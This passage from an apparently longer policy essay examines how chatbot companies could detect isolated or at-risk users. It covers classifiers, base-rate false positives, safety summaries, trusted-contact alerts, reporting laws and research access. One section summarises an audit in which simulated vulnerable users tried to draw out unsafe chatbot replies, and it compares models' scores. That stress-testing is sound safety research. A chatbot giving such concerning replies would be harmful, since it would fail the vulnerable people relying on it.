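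A limit that applied only to companionship use would avoid restricting programmers, but the evidence doesn't justify that either. Companionship users' lower wellbeing may have preceded their chatbot use, and the older adults in Guangzhou who used chatbots for company were less lonely than those who didn't. In the one-year follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, intensity of use predicted who would still be using the chatbots, but companionship use did not.

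Time limits are easier to justify when the amount of use is itself the likely problem, as when a person stops sleeping or a single conversation runs to thousands of messages. A nighttime pause or a limit on conversation length would address those risks more directly than a daily limit. Adults who want to cut back could set their own limit, with a delay before they can raise it, so that a limit set in the afternoon still applies late at night.

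## Identifying and monitoring users at risk

A company has to identify at-risk users before it can treat them differently. It knows when each person writes, for how long and what they say, so it can notice when someone's use doubles within a month or shifts into the night. It can't observe whether that person has friends. If someone's evening use grows from one hour to three, the extra time may have replaced dinner with a partner or watching television alone, and the records would look the same either way.

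The timing and content of people's chats give some indication of their mood. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared the donated chats of 766 people with their answers to the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about recent symptoms of depression. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for everyone else. They also talked about loneliness or isolation more often (in 2.2% of conversations, compared with 0.8%).

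These differences are too small to pick out individuals. The researchers' best model used people's wording to predict who had at least moderate symptoms. Given one person with such symptoms and one without, it would rank the person with symptoms higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 34% of the people it flagged had such symptoms, compared with 25% of the whole sample, and it missed half of the people who had them. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the model is too weak for screening. They also point out that people may be awake at night because of shift work, caregiving or insomnia.

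Isolation is harder to detect than low mood because people may never mention that they are isolated. Moore and colleagues instructed their classifier to ignore remarks such as "I work remotely", which describe being alone without expressing any feeling about it.

### Volume, content and questionnaires

The simplest method is to rank users by time spent or messages sent over a month and flag everyone above a cut-off. This takes few resources and doesn't require reading anyone's conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that signs of emotional dependence correlate with high use. But most of the heavy voice users in the OpenAI and MIT study showed little sign of emotional use, and the method misses anyone who gets into trouble in a few short conversations. It is best suited to problems that come directly from long hours of use, such as lost sleep.

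Classifying content takes more work because researchers must decide which signs matter, have people label a sample of conversations, and check whether a model reproduces the labels. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, using 114 conversation histories from 110 Character.AI and Replika users. They listed 14 behaviors relevant to overreliance, which they define as reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. They labeled harm separately so they could check how often it occurred alongside these behaviors.

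At least one of the behaviors appeared in 72 of the 114 histories (63.2%), but visible harm appeared in only 12 (10.5%). Even if all 12 were among the 72, five out of six histories flagged for these behaviors would contain no visible harm. Open-source models detected 12 of the 14 behaviors satisfactorily in at least one setup, though the researchers caution that some behaviors came from only a few users.

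Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to recurring and combined signs instead of single messages, and responding more strongly as the pattern worsens. That makes sense, since only 9.8% of users' messages contained any of the behaviors. However, their data can't show much about how patterns develop, because the median history covered only about two and a half hours among the 63 people whose histories had usable dates. The researchers also removed 41 histories by hand because they consisted entirely of role-play. A company with millions of users would have to automate that step, even though a character's despair can read much like the user's own.

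Models also have trouble recognizing when someone is not lonely. In *Why Are We Lonely?* (2026), GPT-5's judgments about signs of loneliness in Reddit posts matched the reference labels 76–80% of the time. When the correct answer was "no", however, it was right only 63% of the time in a sample from caregivers and 47% in a sample from other people. Some of those errors may have been answers of "not judgeable" rather than "yes". In *Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness* (2025), language models tended to overestimate students' loneliness from smartphone data. Newer models may do better, but when most users are fine, a tendency to overestimate loneliness could wrongly flag many of them.

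A short questionnaire is the only one of the three methods that involves asking users about isolation directly. The Lubben scale has six questions, and a company could offer it at sign-up and again every few months. The main weakness is that people can ignore it. If only 30% of at-risk users complete a questionnaire, and it correctly identifies 90% of those who do, it finds 27% of all at-risk users. Someone who fears losing access to a companion may also give reassuring answers.

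### How many flags would be correct

Suppose that 0.15% of users are at risk, the share of weekly ChatGPT users in whom OpenAI found signs of heightened attachment. Suppose also that a test flags 90% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and does not flag 99% of the others (its specificity). Among a million users, the results would be as follows.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
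| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| All | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags, about 12%, are correct. Specificity would have to rise to about 99.86% for half of the flags to be correct, and even 99% is optimistic for a test based on ordinary conversation. The depression model's published results imply that it wrongly flagged about 32% of the people without moderate symptoms.

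Repeating the test produces more false alarms. If a company ran it every week with a 1% false-positive rate, and the errors fell on users at random each time, about 41% of users who were never at risk would be flagged at least once in a year (1 − 0.99⁵²). If the errors fell on the same users each time, only 1% would be flagged, but they would be flagged every week.

There are about 7.4 wrong flags for each correct one, so a response is worthwhile only if it helps a person at risk at least 7.4 times as much as it harms someone flagged by mistake. Asking how someone is sleeping, or mentioning a helpline once, could easily meet that standard. Locking people out would not, because for every million users it would take the chatbot away from almost 10,000 who were not at risk. Alerting a relative would needlessly expose private conversations in 88% of cases. Even gentle prompts can become a nuisance,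 and Sehgal and colleagues warn that people may dismiss them if they appear in every conversation about health.

A second test can increase the share of flags that are correct. Suppose the company sends all 11,335 flagged users a questionnaire with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and everyone answers. If the two tests make unrelated errors, 1,080 people at risk and about 1,000 others would remain flagged, so 52% of the flags would be correct. That might justify offering a conversation with a trained person, but it would be a poor basis for a lockout. Together, the two tests would also miss 420 of the 1,500 people at risk.

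Flags are also more reliable in a higher-risk group. If heavy, isolated users had ten times the average risk, or 1.5%, about 58% of the first test's flags in that group would be correct. But a company would first have to find out which users were isolated, probably by asking them.

### Safety summaries

A person may mention suicidal thoughts on Monday and ask an ambiguous question about medication on Thursday. If ChatGPT treats the second conversation as new, it may miss the danger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", a method for carrying warning signs from one conversation into later ones.

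A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier signs of risk. The notes are separate from the memory that personalizes ChatGPT's replies, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It may then try to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or direct the person to help. OpenAI's announcement does not give the retention period or specify whether users can read and correct the notes.

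The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional dependence, loneliness or heavy use, so they are not a system for finding isolated users.

| Test conversations | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

These figures refer to how often the model gave the intended safe reply in simulated high-risk conversations. As with its October 2025 figures, OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The single-conversation results reflect training to notice warning signs within a chat, so they do not measure the benefit of the stored notes.

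In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake can affect later conversations. For example, if a summary attributed a fictional character's suicidal thoughts to the user writing the story, ChatGPT might become overly cautious with that user for as long as the summary lasted. OpenAI reports that users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

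### Alerts to a trusted contact

ChatGPT can also alert another person, but only if the user has agreed in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and offers ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then review the case and decide whether to send a brief alert. The alert gives the general reason for concern but includes no chat details or transcripts. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour.

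Consent and human review address much of the objection to alerting others. But human review is practical only for a small number of cases. With 800 million weekly users, the test in the example above would produce about nine million flags a week, far too many for what OpenAI calls a small team. The feature therefore needs a much narrower trigger.

Trusted Contact is also least useful to isolated people, because someone with nobody to name can't turn it on. A company could let these users name a crisis service or a volunteer befriending group instead, if the organization agreed to take them on.

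The law is beginning to require something similar for children. California's Adam's Law, signed in September 2026 and named after Adam Raine, will replace SB 243's protections for minors, including the three-hour break reminders. According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), an operator that finds a child in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm must either alert a parent linked to the child's account or connect the child directly with a crisis line. The second option matters for children whose parents contribute to their distress. Most of the law's duties begin in July 2027.

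### Why risk does not belong to the user alone

Labeling someone "high-risk" assumes that the danger stays with them from one conversation to the next. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots treat different kinds of users by having a language model play those users. The simulated users combined one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six intents, such as seeking reassurance, becoming dependent on the chatbot or getting help with a risky plan. The model played each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Another model scored how concerning the chatbot's behavior was, from 1 to 10.

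Conversations were scored as most concerning for simulated users with psychosis or mania and least concerning for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. But the effect of a vulnerability depended on what the user wanted. Conversations with the obsessive-compulsive users became more concerning when those users sought dependence or help with risky actions.

Scores also depended on the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the lowest possible score, and the next best model, GPT-5, averaged 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest average. Identifying vulnerable users would have made Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost no safer, because it already behaved well with nearly all of them. Applying whatever made it safer to the other models would protect vulnerable users without anyone having to identify them.

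Scores also rose as conversations went on, partly because the researchers told the simulated user to try to draw out a safety failure and ended the conversation when it succeeded. Their intervention test is more informative. When they rewrote a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply to be safer and let the conversation continue, its later replies scored about 0.41 points lower over the next five exchanges, which is a modest gain but came from changing only one message.

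The study measured what chatbots wrote, not whether anyone was harmed, and it did not vary isolation or hours of use. It also tested the models outside their consumer apps, which may have extra safeguards. Clinicians' ratings correlated only moderately with the automated scores (0.49), though the clinicians' ratings correlated slightly less with one another (0.41). Weilnhammer and colleagues designed the method to compare chatbots and warn against using it to predict an individual's risk.

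A company could still use the study's main result by responding to the current conversation. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet doesn't need different treatment because they were distressed in March. Sehgal and colleagues suggest comparing each person with their own usual behavior, for example by offering help only when someone discloses much more than usual. This approach would suit people who always write openly, but it could miss someone who has been in distress since their first message.

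### Privacy and the risk of silence

Chatbot companies already hold revealing information about their users. In *ChatGPT knows everything about its users*, Werdmuller (2026) quotes a Futurism article on a study of memories stored by ChatGPT. ChatGPT created 96% of these memories without the user's direction, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. A score for loneliness or dependence would add a conclusion that the user never stated and might dispute.

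A company that sells advertising could also use such a score to choose whom to target, and an insurer or a spouse's lawyer might try to obtain it. A label can stigmatize users even if nobody outside the company learns of it, because a person who notices that the chatbot has become more guarded may conclude that it considers them unstable.

Some of the exposure is avoidable. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing a system that would detect patterns of misuse and send the company only a narrow safety signal, without the underlying prompts or replies. But Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* notes that the system is for business customers, not consumer ChatGPT plans. A similar system for consumers could keep staff from reading private chats,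 but the signal would still be sensitive.

The most serious objection is that monitoring could silence the people it is meant to help. Many people confide in a chatbot because they expect it not to judge them or tell anyone. If a third of the at-risk users in the earlier example stopped mentioning their problems, the test would find 900 of them instead of 1,350. It would still produce almost 10,000 false alarms, so only 8% of flags would be correct. Isolated people who stopped confiding in ChatGPT might tell nobody, because they are less likely to have a friend they can talk to instead.

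It is unknown how many people would stop sharing their feelings if they were monitored, and the number probably depends on what happens after the system flags someone. People have more reason to hide their feelings from a system that may cut off their access or call their family than from one that only asks a kind question. A company could test this by telling randomly chosen groups of consenting users about different monitoring policies and comparing how much they disclose. It should also clearly tell everyone which policy it actually uses, because people who discover secret monitoring are likely to trust the chatbot less.

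### Measuring harm without labeling people

A company can find out whether harm is concentrated among heavy, isolated users without deciding who is at risk. It could invite a random sample to complete questionnaires on isolation, loneliness, dependence and mental health, then repeat them after six months and a year. With consent, researchers would link the answers to records of personal use. They would then divide people into tenths by time spent, split each tenth into isolated and connected users, and publish four figures for each of the 20 groups:

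- the number of people
- the share with each problem at the start
- the share who developed it later
- the share who dropped out

These figures would test whether heavy, isolated users face higher risk, whether heavy use and isolation together add extra risk, and whether this group accounts for a large share of the total harm. Counting only new problems would reduce the influence of people who were already unwell, but determining whether chatbot use caused the harm would still require an experiment.

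The sample would have to be large. Out of 100,000 people, 10,000 would be in the top tenth for use, and if a quarter of those were isolated, there would be 2,500 heavy, isolated users. If 2% of them developed serious depression over the year, that would be 50 people, and the margin of error on that rate would be about half a percentage point. Suicide attempts would probably be too rare to compare without linking chatbot records to health records for a far larger population.

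Companies could also use classifiers for population estimates. A test that is too inaccurate to identify individuals can still measure how common a problem is, provided that its error rates are known:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example, the test flagged 1.1335% of users. The formula gives (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0015, which is the true 0.15%. But a small error in the assumed specificity changes the estimate a lot. If a company assumed a specificity of 99.1% instead of the correct 99%, it would get 0.26%.

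Comparing light and heavy users this way is also difficult because heavy users' longer conversations produce more false alarms. Suppose 0.15% of each group is at risk, but the false-alarm rate is 0.5% for light users and 2% for heavy users. The test would flag more than three times as large a share of heavy users, so harm would seem to be concentrated among them even though the two groups were equally at risk. Companies would therefore need to measure error rates separately at each level of use.

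### What companies have to report

None of the main reporting rules requires figures like these. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year from July 2027. The reports will include only the number of crisis referrals in the previous year and the operator's protocols for suicidal ideation. They cannot include personal information about users, and the office will publish the data.

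A count of referrals is a poor measure of risk. A total of 100,000 could mean that 100,000 people each saw one referral or that 1,000 people each saw 100. The total would also rise if a company improved its detection, so a safer chatbot could look more dangerous. Companies could make the figures much more useful, without identifying anyone, by also reporting the number of users, the number who received at least one referral, and a breakdown by level of use. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required regular outside audits and data on how often suicidal ideation occurred.

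Adam's Law restores audits for chatbots that children use. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the bill's authors, says that independent auditors will send their findings to the Attorney General, who will also oversee incident reporting. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) says that the audit reports will be confidential, but that the Attorney General will publish an annual report on them starting in 2028. The audits check compliance with child-safety rules, so they won't necessarily measure whether heavy or isolated users are worse off, and they don't cover harm to adults.

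Twelve states now have companion chatbot laws, some of which take effect in 2027. All of them require operators to detect expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm and refer users to help (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a plan for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon requires operators to draw on clinical best practice when deciding what more to do for someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information. These duties depend on what a person says, so an isolated user who never mentions suicide or self-harm would not trigger them.

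OpenAI will face broader duties in the European Union. In August 2026, the European Commission announced that the company must assess and reduce systemic risks from ChatGPT by January 2027, including risks to users' mental wellbeing (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The assessment could include outcomes by level of use and isolation, but the announcement does not specifically require this.

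### What independent researchers can study

The same designation will let vetted outside researchers request data from OpenAI, starting in January 2027, to study systemic risks and whether the company's measures against them work (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Other researchers get access only to publicly available data, which would be of little use for studying private conversations.

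This access may not cover every conversation, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine and many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a related system that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment. If regulators or courts disagree, researchers may get data on searches but not on the long personal conversations that matter here.

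For now, researchers rely largely on people who donate their chats. Nguyen and colleagues analyzed conversations from an earlier survey of 303 Character.AI and Replika users. Of these, 167 agreed to share their chats, but 37 sent only screenshots of fragments, which left 130 donors with usable chats. That is too few to study people who are both isolated and among the heaviest users, and those who agree to donate may differ from those who refuse.

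Company records alone wouldn't be enough to identify heavy, isolated users, because they don't show who is isolated. An independent research group could survey a random sample of users about isolation and hold the answers itself, while the company supplied usage data under a coded identifier. The researchers could then study isolation and heavy use together without the company learning which users are isolated.
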